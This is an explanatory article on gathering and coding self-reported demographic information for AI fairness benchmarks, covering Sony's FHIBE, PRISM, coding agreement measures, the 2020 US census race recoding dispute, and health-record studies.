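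Most of the other costs come from asking people about themselves at all. Obtaining and managing consent from everyone pictured takes software and staff that a small research group may not have. Andrews and colleagues suggest that such groups pool their resources. They concede that their methods may not extend to the billions of images used to train large models. GeoDE, a collection of about 62,000 photographs of objects with no personal information, cost $1.08 per image. At that price, a billion images would cost more than a billion dollars, even without collecting any information about identity. Andrews and colleagues respond partly by arguing that the field should depend less on enormous datasets. They wrote their advice mainly for evaluation datasets, which can be much smaller.

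### FHIBE, Sony's attempt to follow the advice

In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Morgan Scheuerman, who led the 2019 test of commercial gender classifiers, is a co-author of the paper.

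Sony hired data companies to recruit participants, who submitted photographs of themselves, the earliest from 2011. Participants answered questions about each photograph, except that they gave their ancestry only once. All the materials were in English, and participants had to pass a short English test, so the dataset cannot show how people would describe themselves in other languages.

FHIBE let participants type their own answers for eye colour, hair type, hairstyle, nationality and several other attributes, according to the question list in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Participants could not do this for pronouns, ancestry, skin tone or disability, which include the main attributes examined in most fairness audits.

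| Attribute | Answers offered | What Sony releases |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | She, he, they, ze, "None of the above", "Prefer not to say" | Answer for each image |
| Ancestry | Five world regions and optional subregions | Answer for each person |
| Nationality | 225 options and a write-in | Answer for each image, without the written text |
| Eye colour, hair type and hair colour | Short lists and a write-in | Answer for each image, without the written text |
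| Country of residence | Country list and a write-in | Totals, or details on request |
| Disability | Six kinds of difficulty, "None of the above", "Prefer not to say" | Totals only |
| Pregnancy | Short list, optional | Totals only |
| Height and weight | A number | Totals only |
| Biological relation to another person pictured | Yes or no | Totals only |

The supplement explains at length why Sony asked about pronouns and ancestry, but gives no reason for leaving write-in options out of those questions. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) say only that Sony provided open-ended options "where possible" in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*.

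One possible reason is that Sony had quotas to fill. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) gives the target as roughly equal numbers of images in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. With five age bands and five ancestry regions, 50 groups allow only two pronoun categories, presumably "she" and "he". Recruiters cannot fill quotas for answers that nobody has anticipated. But Sony could still have added a write-in and left the written answers out of the quotas.

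### What happened to the written answers

Sony recorded every written answer as "Not listed" and, citing privacy, did not publish the wording. The concern is disclosure risk, the chance that a published record can be traced to the person it describes. Andrews and colleagues wanted a write-in so that participants could express themselves and their answers could improve the next list. Withholding the wording weakens both reasons, because only Sony can read the answers or use them.

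In the published data, "Not listed" works much like "Other", the label that Andrews and colleagues wanted to avoid. This affected one of FHIBE's own results. Sony compared the median scores of Cascade Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines people in photographs, across facial hair colours. The worst group was "Not listed", with a median 11% below that of people with dark brown or black facial hair. Researchers outside Sony can look at the photographs to find out which colours were involved, but they could not identify an unlisted nationality that way.

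Sony also had to check the free text for offensive content. At a late stage of quality control, it excluded about 27 of the remaining 15,980 images (0.17%) because either the picture or the free text was offensive.

### Pronouns instead of gender

Sony did not ask for gender identity or sex recorded at birth because both can put some people at risk. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, explains that people more often share their pronouns publicly, and that pronouns reveal less about a person's identity, history or biology. (One passage of the datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the attributes participants reported. This seems to be an error, since neither is in the question list.)

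According to the supplement, pronouns are no worse than gender or sex for analysing images, because gender and sex are also unreliable guides to how someone looks. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that publishing someone's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some jurisdictions.

Recording pronouns protects trans participants partly because it does not identify them as trans. A trans man who chooses "he" has the same label as any other man, so an auditor cannot use FHIBE to find out whether a system works worse for trans men. The 2019 test of gender classifiers found a large gap of this kind, but an auditor who repeated that test on FHIBE would see only the average for everyone who chose "he".

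FHIBE has labels for people who use neither "she" nor "he", but it includes very few of them. Participants make 10,941 appearances in the dataset, counting both people in the 623 photographs that show two. In Sony's tests of person detection, the counts for the five age bands add up to this total, but those for "she" and "he" add up to 10,862. At least 79 appearances therefore belong to people who chose neither. The average participant appears between five and six times, so this is probably about 14 people.

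The published results by pronoun compare only "she" and "he". Sony used only groups with at least ten participants when it tested for gaps between combined groups. Fourteen people split between "they", "ze" and the two remaining answers would probably not have met that threshold. A write-in would not have solved this, because it could only have divided them further. Sony would have needed to recruit more of these participants, as Wang and colleagues did for their survey.

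Sony also wanted diversity among the annotators who outlined bodies and faces in the photographs. To check this, it counted anyone who had chosen both "she" and "he", or neither, as half a woman and half a man. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the totals don't show, for example, that an annotator uses only "they".

### Ancestry instead of race

Sony avoided racial categories because they differ between countries and some countries, such as France, have strict laws against collecting racial information. Regions of the world are easier to understand across countries. The supplement acknowledges that some people don't know their family history, that others have ties to many places, and that ancestry may not match appearance.

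FHIBE's list avoids some gaps in earlier ones. For example, most people from the Middle East and North Africa can choose Western Asia or Northern Africa. Participants can also choose several regions. The counts for the five regions add up to 11,349, which is 408 more than the number of appearances, so at most 408 appearances (3.7%) belong to people who chose more than one.

The list also has gaps. A Navajo participant would probably choose Northern America, and so might a White or Black American whose great-grandparents were all born in the United States. An auditor would need other information to tell them apart. FHIBE also records skin tone, which would distinguish some of them but would not identify the Navajo participant as Indigenous.

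Sony's way of counting can also hide differences between subregions. Participants had to choose a region but could leave out the subregion. When Xiang and colleagues compared subregions, they counted anyone who had chosen only "Africa" in all five African subregions. In an invented example, a system has an error rate of 10% for 100 people who chose Eastern Africa, 2% for 100 who chose Western Africa, and 6% for 100 who chose only "Africa". Adding the last group to both of the others gives rates of 8% and 4%, which halves the gap. An auditor can avoid the problem by leaving people who chose only "Africa" out of subregion comparisons and reporting them separately.

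Physical features are less objective than Andrews and colleagues suggested. Sony checked the labels from its two main data companies against the judgement of its own specialists on a sample of 500 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement scores were 0.53 and 0.48 for apparent skin tone, chosen from six shades, and 0.94 and 0.96 for facial hairstyle. Participants had reported their own apparent skin tone, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference between seeing oneself and seeing a photograph.

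### What the detailed labels revealed

FHIBE's most useful findings came from combining many fixed-list questions. In one test, models decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Sony set each model's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. FaceNet, an older model, correctly matched 82% of same-person pairs for people who use "he" and 60% for people who use "she". ArcFace matched 98% and 87% respectively.

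Xiang and colleagues traced the lower accuracy for people who use "she" to their more varied hairstyles. This suggests that a developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting many more photographs of women. With pronoun data alone, researchers could have found the gap but would have had no reason to suggest this remedy. The analysis is observational, so other differences between the photographs may also have contributed to the gap.

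Self-reported pronouns were useful in a test of the image-text model CLIP, which often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as people with long hair who use "he". Annotators who judged gender from appearance might have made the same mistake, and the test would then have counted some of CLIP's errors as correct.

Xiang and colleagues also found much larger gaps between groups defined by both ancestry and skin tone than between groups defined by only one of them. Some of the increase may come from having more groups, since the measure compares the best and worst groups, and a larger set tends to include more extreme scores. The researchers adjusted their significance tests for this, but that does not correct the size of the gaps.

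Even with fixed lists, combining pronouns, age band, ancestry subregion and skin tone splits the dataset into 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. The average participant appears more than five times, so many of these groups contain only one or two people. Adding written answers would have made the groups even smaller.

### Who may use FHIBE, and what it cost

Anyone can download FHIBE after registering and agreeing to its terms. Users may test systems for bias with it but may not train AI models on it, except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias. They may not try to identify participants or use the data to predict sensitive traits such as race or gender. Xiang told AIhub that this mattered because FHIBE's many demographic labels could otherwise help someone build a race or gender classifier.

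These terms protect participants from a use that many would object to. They also seem to restrict some research on the labels themselves. Khan and Fu's comparison of racial labels, for example, depended on training race classifiers. The exception for bias tools might cover a similar study of ancestry in FHIBE, but a cautious researcher would ask Sony first.

Sony also removed information that could help identify people. It replaced exact capture times with the month and a six-hour window, and used image-generating software to erase bystanders, licence plates and documents. Participants' faces remain, so Hutiri and Hoag say Sony cannot guarantee anonymity.

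Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then tries to replace each withdrawn photograph with one whose subject has the same pronouns, age group and ancestry region, and tells users to delete the old version. Finding a match is easier with fixed categories, since Sony could rarely find a replacement whose subject had written the same self-description.

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It published 10,318 of the images, at a total cost of about $74 each, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The money also paid for consent, photography and detailed outlines of bodies and faces, so we can't tell from these figures how much the demographic questions cost, with or without write-ins.

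Paying for self-reported data also gave some participants a reason to lie about themselves or submit someone else's photographs, because the data companies offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images linked to 1,718 participants. It then searched for photographs of 400 randomly chosen remaining participants and found 14 of them online, or 3.5%. Some of these people may have submitted their own photographs after posting them elsewhere, so not all 14 were necessarily frauds.

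Sony could not check pronouns or ages against any record and accepted them as reported. The usual argument for self-reported labels is that people know themselves best, but it fails if someone other than the person in the picture fills in the form.

### Casual Conversations v2

Meta had already released a large dataset with self-reported labels, Casual Conversations v2, in 2023. Xiang and colleagues describe it as 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants reported their own age, gender, language, disability status and location, while annotators judged skin tone, voice and recording conditions. Most were filmed indoors and show only the head and shoulders, so researchers cannot use them to test systems that track whole bodies.

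Meta and Sony made different choices about gender. Meta's list separates trans women from cis women, so an auditor can calculate an error rate for trans women if there are enough of them. It also lets anyone with access to the labels see which participants are trans. Meta's licence limits this risk somewhat by barring users from training models with certain labels. The extra detail about gender comes from a longer fixed list, which did not require people to write anything.

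### Accents in people's own words

Speech datasets have gone further with open fields, at least for accents. Accent matters to a fairness audit because speech recognisers often make more mistakes with some accents than with others. Accents are also hard to capture in a fixed list, since a person may have moved between countries or speak English as a third language.

Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings by volunteers, used to ask English speakers to choose from a fixed list of accents, most of them named after countries or regions. Mozilla later let contributors describe their accents in their own words. Kathy Reid and Elizabeth Williams studied these descriptions in *Common Voice and accent choice* (2023) and found that they varied widely. Some contributors named a place, while others mentioned their first language or how strong their accent was.

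These answers are richer than the old list, but two people with similar accents may no longer share a label. An auditor can try to recover groups by searching for keywords, but a search for "Scottish" would find "slight Scottish accent" and miss "Glaswegian". It would also find "my wife is Scottish and I've picked some of it up", and the auditor would have to decide whether that person belongs in the group. PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, raises similar questions because participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words.

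The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus (EdAcc) contains almost 40 hours of video calls between pairs of friends. The speakers described their own accents, and a linguist standardised the descriptions before publication so that different wordings for the same accent would share a label. This takes expert time, which is manageable for a small corpus but would be much harder for Common Voice's many thousands of contributors. The final label also depends partly on the linguist's judgement, but the linguist starts from the speaker's own description, unlike an annotator who has only a recording.

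## How is free text turned into groups that can be compared?

Coding means sorting free text into categories or themes so that the answers can be counted. The linguist who gave EdAcc's speakers standard accent labels was coding their answers, and an auditor who collects ethnicity in an open field has to do the same. Otherwise, "Viet", "vietnamese" and "Vietnamese-American" would be three separate groups, each perhaps too small for a useful error rate.

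### Building the list of codes

Coders can use existing categories, such as those of the US federal standard, or build categories from the answers, as Wang and colleagues did with software that looked for recurring themes. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) published the instructions they gave coders for building categories from open survey answers by PhD students across Europe. Each coder skims all the answers, then goes through them line by line and gives each one a code, a short word or phrase for what it means. An answer can get several codes, and the coder reuses existing codes where possible. The coder then groups the codes into broader themes that are neither too specific nor too general. For ethnicity, a coder might group the codes "Vietnamese" and "Hmong" under the theme "Southeast Asian".

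The codes go into a codebook, which gives each one a definition, some examples and rules for difficult answers. An invented codebook for ethnicity might treat five answers like this:

| Answer | Code | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Viet" | Vietnamese | Accept abbreviations and misspellings |
| "half Irish half Jamaican" | Irish; Jamaican | Give one code for each origin named |
| "american" | Unclear | A nationality does not settle ethnicity |
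| "none of your business" | Declined | Do not guess |
| Left blank | Missing | Keep separate from "Declined" |

Other researchers could reasonably write different rules. Some might add "White" and "Black" to the second answer, while others might not, since not everyone with Irish or Jamaican origins belongs to those groups.

To test the codebook, two people independently apply it to the same sample of answers. Hiding other information about the respondent also helps. In *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records* (Krobath, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), coders classified what parents had written about their children's race without seeing which boxes the parents had ticked, so the boxes could not influence the coding.

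### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which both coders gave the same code. This can be misleading, because two people who assigned codes at random would still agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. As with the Fleiss' kappa that Khan and Fu used, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

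Suppose two coders read 100 answers and decide whether each writer is Hispanic. Both say yes to 15 and no to 70. The first coder alone says yes to 5, and the second alone says yes to 10. They agree on 85 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. The first coder says yes 20% of the time and the second 25%. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of answers and no to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Researchers conventionally call 0.61 or more "substantial" agreement, so these coders fall just short despite agreeing on 85% of answers.

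Correcting for chance agreement matters most for small groups. If two coders each mark 10 of 1,000 people as non-binary but agree on only five of them, they agree on 99% of the answers, yet kappa is only 0.49. An auditor who saw only the 99% would not know that the coders disagreed about 10 of the 15 people whom at least one of them marked as non-binary.

Kappa does not measure whether the coders are right. If both assume that "Indian" always means someone with roots in India, they will agree perfectly and misclassify every Native American who used the word.

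Coders usually settle disagreements by discussion or by taking the majority view of three people, then rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among human coders, and between humans and language models. It concludes that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, although researchers had tended to blame the coder or the software.

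### How PRISM sorted 264 descriptions of ethnicity

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,500 people's ratings of conversations with 21 language models, with each rating linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Developers use ratings like these to train chatbots to behave as people prefer. The participants were born in 75 countries, and Kirk and colleagues could find no list of ethnicities or religions that would suit them all. They instead asked people to describe both in their own words, and got 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion.

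They first had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, sort the answers into categories. Some of its labels were wrong or relied on crude generalisations. For example, it put people who had written "american" under White, although the word describes nationality, not ethnicity.

Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand. For ethnicity, they could also use the answers many participants had already given to a short multiple-choice ethnicity question for Prolific, the platform that recruited them. The researchers coded each of the 343 distinct combinations of written answer and Prolific category, so someone who wrote "american" and had chosen Black on Prolific would get a different label from someone who wrote the same word and had chosen White. If the written answer was ambiguous and there was no Prolific category, they recorded "Prefer not to say".

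Coding only the distinct answers saves time. Published figures for the time and cost of coding are scarce, but if each judgement takes 30 seconds, two people working separately would need a combined 25 hours to code 1,500 answers and less than six hours to code 343 distinct combinations.

The two researchers agreed on 94% of the ethnicity combinations and 96% of the religion answers, then discussed the remaining 20 combinations and five answers. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, but kappa, which does, would probably be high too. Even if chance alone would have produced 50% agreement on ethnicity, kappa would be 0.88. GPT-4 Turbo may have raised the agreement, since both researchers were checking labels it had already proposed.

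A bigger weakness is that the researchers coded ambiguous answers as "Prefer not to say". This ethnicity category covers 86 people, or 5.7% of the sample, and combines those who declined to answer with those who wrote something the researchers could not place. A separate "Unclear" code would have kept the two groups apart. The researchers also relied on a fixed list to resolve the answers that free text left open.

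Religion raised a different problem, because people can belong to a religion without believing in it. Kirk and colleagues generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, so a person who wrote "Jewish atheist" would count as Jewish. The rule is reasonable for studying communities but poorly suited to studying what people believe.

PRISM provides ethnicity and religion at three levels of detail: the person's own words, a medium-sized set of categories, and a simpler set for statistics. The medium set for ethnicity separates 14 Middle Eastern or Arab participants, eight Indigenous participants and 17 classed as "Other". The simpler set combines groups like these under "Other", which Kirk and colleagues admit has little real-world meaning. Anyone who wants different categories can regroup the original answers.

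### Do newer models code better?

Several recent studies have compared language models with human coders. None seems to have used short written answers about ethnicity, religion or gender, so these studies are only indirectly relevant to demographic fields.

The broadest comparison is by Nakamura and colleagues, who took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the texts themselves and gave the same codebooks to 165 crowd workers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and much more often than the crowd workers did. The models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the students. The researchers therefore suggest running several models and having people code only the texts on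 which the models differ.

Results vary more for open survey answers. Bergmann and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers, using a score based on how often the two codings agree about whether a pair of answers belongs in the same group. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for the broader themes, but the score for codes ranged from 0.35 on a question about money to 0.85 on a question inviting any other comments. Only one person coded each question, so a low score could be due to the person's coding as much as the model's.

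*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that models came closer than human coders to the reference labels on short sentences, while people did better on complex ones. This is encouraging for demographic fields, where most answers are a word or two. But a short answer like "american" is still hard to code, even for a skilled reader, because it lacks the necessary information.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models to code 756 survey answers, and accepted without further review the 58.9% for which all three chose exactly the same codes. The paper notes that this agreement shows only that the coding is reliable, and that it may still differ from human judgement. If models from several companies have all learned to associate "american"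 with White people, they will agree on the wrong label, and a researcher who reviews only the disagreements will miss the error.

Uneven accuracy can also change the size of the groups. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested models on Germans' written reasons for taking part in a survey. The models classified some categories more accurately than others, which distorted the totals unless the researchers gave them extra training on such answers. In an invented example with 900 White people and 100 Middle Eastern people, a model might label 1% of the White people as Middle Eastern and 30% of the Middle Eastern people as White. It would label about 96% of people correctly but record only 79 as Middle Eastern, nine of whom are White.

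Demographic answers have an advantage over political speeches because the writer usually knows the right code. A researcher can ask a sample of respondents to both write an answer and pick a category, as Pao and Pai did with gender and sexuality, and then compare the codes that people and models assign with the respondents' own choices.

### Coding a whole country

The largest recent exercise in coding identity answers was the 2020 US census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) explains how it differed from the 2010 census, which kept only the first 30 characters of each written answer and gave it at most two codes. The 2010 system would have cut off "MEXICAN AMERICAN INDIAN AND PORTUGUESE AND AFRICAN AMERICAN" after "PO", losing two of the three origins.

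When someone wrote more than two origins under the race question in the 2010 census, coders also gave priority to those that counted as races. A person who wrote Cuban, Thai and Filipino received codes for Thai and Filipino, and the census counted them as Asian.

For 2020, the Bureau kept up to 200 characters of each answer and gave it up to six codes. Its specialists coded the origins from left to right, regardless of group. They used a single code list for the race and Hispanic questions, so they could now code a Hispanic origin written under race. The census counted the person who wrote Cuban, Thai and Filipino as both Asian and "Some Other Race", the category it uses for Hispanic answers to the race question. Processing and coding the country's answers lasted from April to December 2020.

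These changes kept more of what people wrote. The dispute is about the next step, in which the Bureau used the codes to assign each person to one or more races. In *The Multiracial Complication*, Starr and Pao (2024) explain that the form had new lines for the origins of White and Black respondents, and that if a person wrote an origin that did not belong to the race they had ticked, an algorithm added another race. Some examples in the table come from their paper, and others come from *Leadership Conference Comments on the Proposed Race/Ethnicity Code List* (2025), a letter to the Bureau from a coalition of civil rights organisations.

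| Race ticked | Origin written | Races recorded |
|---|---|---|
| White | Argentina | White and Some Other Race |
| White | South African | White and Black |
| White | Cherokee, English, German | White and American Indian |
| Black | Dominican | Black and Some Other Race |
| Black | British | Black and White |

Under the rule, a Black woman who ticked one box and left the write-in line empty was recorded as Black, but one who also wrote that she was British was recorded as multiracial. The rule also treated South Africa as a Black place of origin, although most South Africans in the United States are White.

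### The multiracial boom

According to the census, the share of Americans of two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and their number rose by 276%. The share who were only White fell from 72.4% to 61.6%. Many news reports described a multiracial boom.

Starr and Pao argue that most of this boom was a statistical illusion. The same Bureau's yearly American Community Survey had put the multiracial share at 3.4% in 2019, and the true share is unlikely to have tripled in a year. More children of mixed couples, or a growing willingness to identify as multiracial, should have raised the count most among the young, as happened between 2000 and 2010. But between 2010 and 2020, the count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or over, and by much less among young people.

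They then compared the 2019 American Community Survey with the 2021 survey, which used the Bureau's new methods. Among Hispanic respondents, the number recorded as only White fell by about two-thirds, while the number recorded as White and Some Other Race grew about eightfold. In the census, the number of multiracial Hispanic people rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million. The total multiracial population grew by about 25 million, so Hispanic people accounted for roughly 70% of the increase.

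More fundamentally, Starr and Pao argue that the Bureau confused ancestry with identity. Someone may write "Cherokee" because of a family story or a DNA test and still think of themselves as White. The Bureau also recorded people as Hispanic when they said they were not but named a Latin American origin under race. This hides a social change, as some descendants of Latin American immigrants stop identifying as Hispanic.

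The rule also affects fairness measurement. For civil rights enforcement, the federal government counts a person who is White and one minority race as a member of that minority. A White person who wrote "South African" could therefore be counted in the benchmark for Black Americans. Surveys that adjust their results to match census totals are affected by the same classification, even though they did not recode their own respondents' answers about race.

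The U.S. Census Bureau rejects Starr and Pao's criticism. Its *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) had already attributed the changes largely to better questions and processing, along with some demographic change. According to The Independent's *Census officials defend the method that led to an increase*, the Bureau answered Starr and Pao that millions more people had given multiple responses to the race question than in 2010. Some researchers had asked the Bureau to process the 2020 answers by the 2010 method so that the results would be comparable. The Bureau replied that this would be inaccurate because the 2020 form had more places to write and collected more answers. Starr responded that the Bureau could release the data and let researchers judge.

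The Bureau is right that 2010 is a poor baseline, since that census discarded some of what people had written. But its reply does not address the main complaint, because a person who ticked White and wrote "Argentina" gave two responses without necessarily claiming two races. Starr and Pao's evidence is indirect, because the question and the coding rule changed together and their comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The Bureau has not published how many people it reclassified after they ticked a single box. *Rise of Multiracials* supports a middle position, finding some real growth in multiracial identification, particularly among Asian and Black people, and a spike among Hispanic people in the "Some Other Race" category when the coding changed. William Frey, a demographer at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that the change was not "that big of a deal" for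 most users, according to ABC News' *Multiracial boom in 2020 census was mostly an illusion, researchers say*.

The Bureau later undoes part of this coding. The Leadership Conference's *MARC File* (2025) describes a modified version of the census data without the category "Some Other Race". If a person is coded as "Some Other Race" and another race, the Bureau drops "Some Other Race", so the Dominican respondent in the table is again coded only as Black. The South African respondent remains White and Black. For people whose only race is "Some Other Race", a statistical model assigns a different race.

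### Jokes, protests and unclear answers

Some people use open gender fields to object to the question. In three surveys, the National Center for Education Statistics, a US federal agency, let about 132,000 students and graduates write in a gender or sexual orientation that was not listed. Richards, Christopher and Spiegelman (2022), in *Assessing Open-Ended Self-Reports of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity*, had three researchers code the answers independently, and counted an answer as meaningful if at least two of them judged it so. They sorted the rest into political protests, complaints about the wording, refusals, answers from people who were unsure, repeats of a listed option, and unintelligible text.

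Protests such as "there are only 2 genders" made up between 3% and 43% of the written answers about gender, depending on the survey. Only 0.3% to 1% of respondents wrote anything about gender, so protesters were at most about 0.4% of the whole sample. They would have little effect on the error rate for men or women, but could badly distort the rate for everyone else. For example, if a system had an error rate of 10% for non-binary people and 2% for protesters, and an auditor put all the written answers in one group, with 43% from protesters and the rest from non-binary people, the group's error rate would be 6.6%.

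The useful answers included identities missing from the form's options. "Nonbinary" was the most common write-in gender, making up 14% to 41% of the answers, and many people wrote "pansexual" or "asexual" as their sexual orientation. Richards and colleagues suggest considering these terms for future lists, after testing whether they would confuse other respondents.

Coders have to decide which answers are jokes. *Life satisfaction and mental health among transgender students in Norway* describes how two experts sorted 87 written answers about gender. They combined 69, including "gender fluid" and "agender", into a non-binary group and left out the other 18, including "helicopter", which echoes an internet joke about transgender people. Coders need some knowledge to recognise both jokes and sincere answers. Someone who had never heard of "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans,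 might class it as unintelligible. Requiring two of three coders to agree would not help if none of them knew the word.

A hostile answer may still contain the information the researcher wanted. Only three of PRISM's 1,500 participants described their gender in their own words, and one of them complained about "wokery" before adding that he was male. Kirk and colleagues coded him as male. When an answer was not very clear, they recorded "Prefer not to say" to avoid overriding anyone's description of themselves.

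Less careful rules can erase information that people chose to give. In a small survey described in *Master of Public Health in Health Equity and Criminal Justice*, the researchers grouped "Trans Male" with "Male" and "M", which removed the distinction between trans men and other men in the written answer. They also put a respondent who had written "Amazing" under "Other".

Coders also need a rule for blank fields. The engineering survey treated blanks as missing answers and excluded them from its percentages, but gave typed non-answers such as "NA" their own code. This distinction can help an auditor, because a person who types "NA" has seen the question, whereas a person who leaves the field blank may have stopped before reaching it.

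### What patients write

Health researchers have more experience than AI developers with written answers about race, since many medical forms offer "other" with a space to explain. Krobath and colleagues pooled eight studies of children's health from 1999 to 2018, in which 7,530 parents reported their child's race or ethnicity. The parents' written answers named 101 distinct groups. The researchers coded these into the federal categories and compared the results with the boxes the parents ticked.

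About 4% of the children (303) ended up in a different category, and 163 of them came from the 281 whose parents had ticked "other race". Of those 163, 88 moved to Black. An analyst who had dropped everyone marked "other race" would have lost all 163. The number of Black children rose from 1,482 to 1,594, often because a parent had written "Haitian", "Cape Verdean" or "Black".

This coding has the same weakness as the census recoding. The parents of these 88 children could have ticked "Black or African American" but did not. Some may have overlooked the box or found the label confusing, and in those cases the coding probably improved the data. Others may see being Haitian as different from being Black in the American sense, and Krobath and colleagues mention research on such differences between immigrants and Black people born in the United States. Researchers cannot tell which explanation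 is right from the written answer alone.

Some answers, such as "American", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Massachusetts", fit no category in the federal scheme. Many parents wrote "Brazilian", which the federal definition of Hispanic excludes because it refers to Spanish culture. The researchers followed the federal standard in classifying children described as Lebanese as White, although they call that classification inappropriate.

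Other health studies use written answers mainly to improve their forms or records. Dawson, Finn and colleagues, in *Analyzing Patient-Provided Responses to Improve Collection of Health Equity Data Elements*, examined 3,381 answers that patients typed into an online portal about their gender identity, sexual orientation, pronouns and military service, to find common responses that could be added to the form. Williamson, Hayes and colleagues, in *Expanding Race and Ethnicity Information Beyond Limited Preset Categories*, compared the medical records of 337 patients in the south-eastern United States with the patients' own answers. Self-reported answers were generally more complete, and open ones gave details such as "Vietnamese" and "Haitian-American". They also represented Middle Eastern and North African patients better.

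### Who chooses the category?

A sceptic could say that coding restores the fixed list, since each person ends up in one of a few groups chosen by a coder. *Health Perceptions and Practices of a Telewellness Fitness Program* describes a study that used open boxes so that participants could report their race in language comfortable for them. The researchers then grouped the answers under state agencies' categories for consistency with other research. In *Assessment of Health Conditions and Health Service Use Among Transgender Patients*, Canadian researchers collapsed patients' own gender identities into four categories because many groups were small and to protect privacy.

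Coding written answers by rule is worse than a checkbox in one respect, because people can't see or refuse the category they are assigned. A person who writes "British" on a census form never learns that a rule has classified them as White as well as Black.

Unlike a ticked box, a free-text answer keeps the person's original words after it is coded, so other researchers can sort it again. The federal standard that Krobath and colleagues applied classified "Lebanese" as White. The 2024 revision would put it in the new Middle Eastern or North African category, and a researcher could make that change to decades-old records in minutes. If a Lebanese parent had only ticked "White", nobody could now identify the child as Lebanese from the data.

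Other researchers can regroup free-text answers only if someone keeps the full text and lets them use it. PRISM publishes the original answers beside the coded ones, so a researcher who disagrees with a label can replace it. Sony replaced FHIBE's written answers with "Not listed", so no one else can regroup them. The Census Bureau kept only the first 30 characters of each answer in 2010, and it has not released the full race responses from 2020, which outsiders would need to test a different coding rule.

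Recoding also leaves the choice of group to a researcher, even if a different one. The Leadership Conference wants the Census Bureau to reinterview some respondents before the 2030 census, which would let a person who ticked Black and wrote "British" say whether the coding was right.

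## Can a model be tested or trained on self-descriptions?

Once coders have sorted people's own words into groups, an auditor can calculate an error rate for each group, as with checkbox labels. Very few researchers seem to have done this with a working AI system. The closest example is a study of a maths tutor, and most of the pupils in it never mentioned their race.

### "Who am I?" in a maths class

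Belitz, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Identity in Adaptive Learning Systems through Qualitative Data*, studied 118 pupils in a small city in the north-eastern United States. In class, the pupils used MATHia, a program that adapts maths lessons to each pupil and gives hints. They also took the Twenty Statements Test, in which they could answer the question "Who am I?" up to 20 times, and gave more than 19 answers on average.

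The researchers coded the answers for race and ethnicity, for gender, and for a category that emerged from the answers, which they named learning identity and which covers statements such as "I am a student" and "I am good at math". They then checked whether pupils who mentioned each identity completed more lessons over the year than pupils who did not. The correlation in the table (Spearman's rho) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

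| Identity | Pupils who mentioned it | Correlation with lessons completed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | −0.034 | 0.716 |
| Gender | 65 | −0.029 | 0.753 |
| Learning identity | At least 79 | 0.227 | 0.013 |

Belitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond the usual demographic categories when they ask whether a tutor serves everyone well. Learning identity correlates modestly with lessons completed, accounting for about 5% of the variation in pupils' ranks. The direction of causation is also unclear, because pupils who complete many lessons may come to think of themselves as good at maths, in which case learning identity is partly a result of how well the tutor worked for them.

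The results for race do not show whether MATHia works equally well for Black and White pupils, because the study tested only whether a pupil had mentioned race. Suppose White pupils finished 20 more lessons on average than Black pupils, and half of each group mentioned race. Pupils who mentioned race and pupils who did not would have the same average, so the correlation between mentioning race and lessons finished would be zero despite the 20-lesson gap.

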